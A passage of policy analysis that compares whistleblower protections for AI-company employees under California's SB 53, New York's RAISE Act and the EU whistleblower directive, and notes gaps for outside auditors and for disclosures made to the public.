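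Reports from employees are the other way to get around an inactive regulator. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

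Levi and colleagues describe similar protections in Illinois. The RAISE Act has no such protections, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on general labour law. The wording also doesn't clearly cover outside auditors or embedded evaluators, who may know more about a redacted finding than most of the staff. Protected reports can go only to officials or managers, so the law doesn't protect an employee who takes a concern to the public.

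The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further by protecting contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action, usually within three months, or when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 would give no comparable protection to a METR evaluator who took an ignored finding at a Californian developer to a newspaper.
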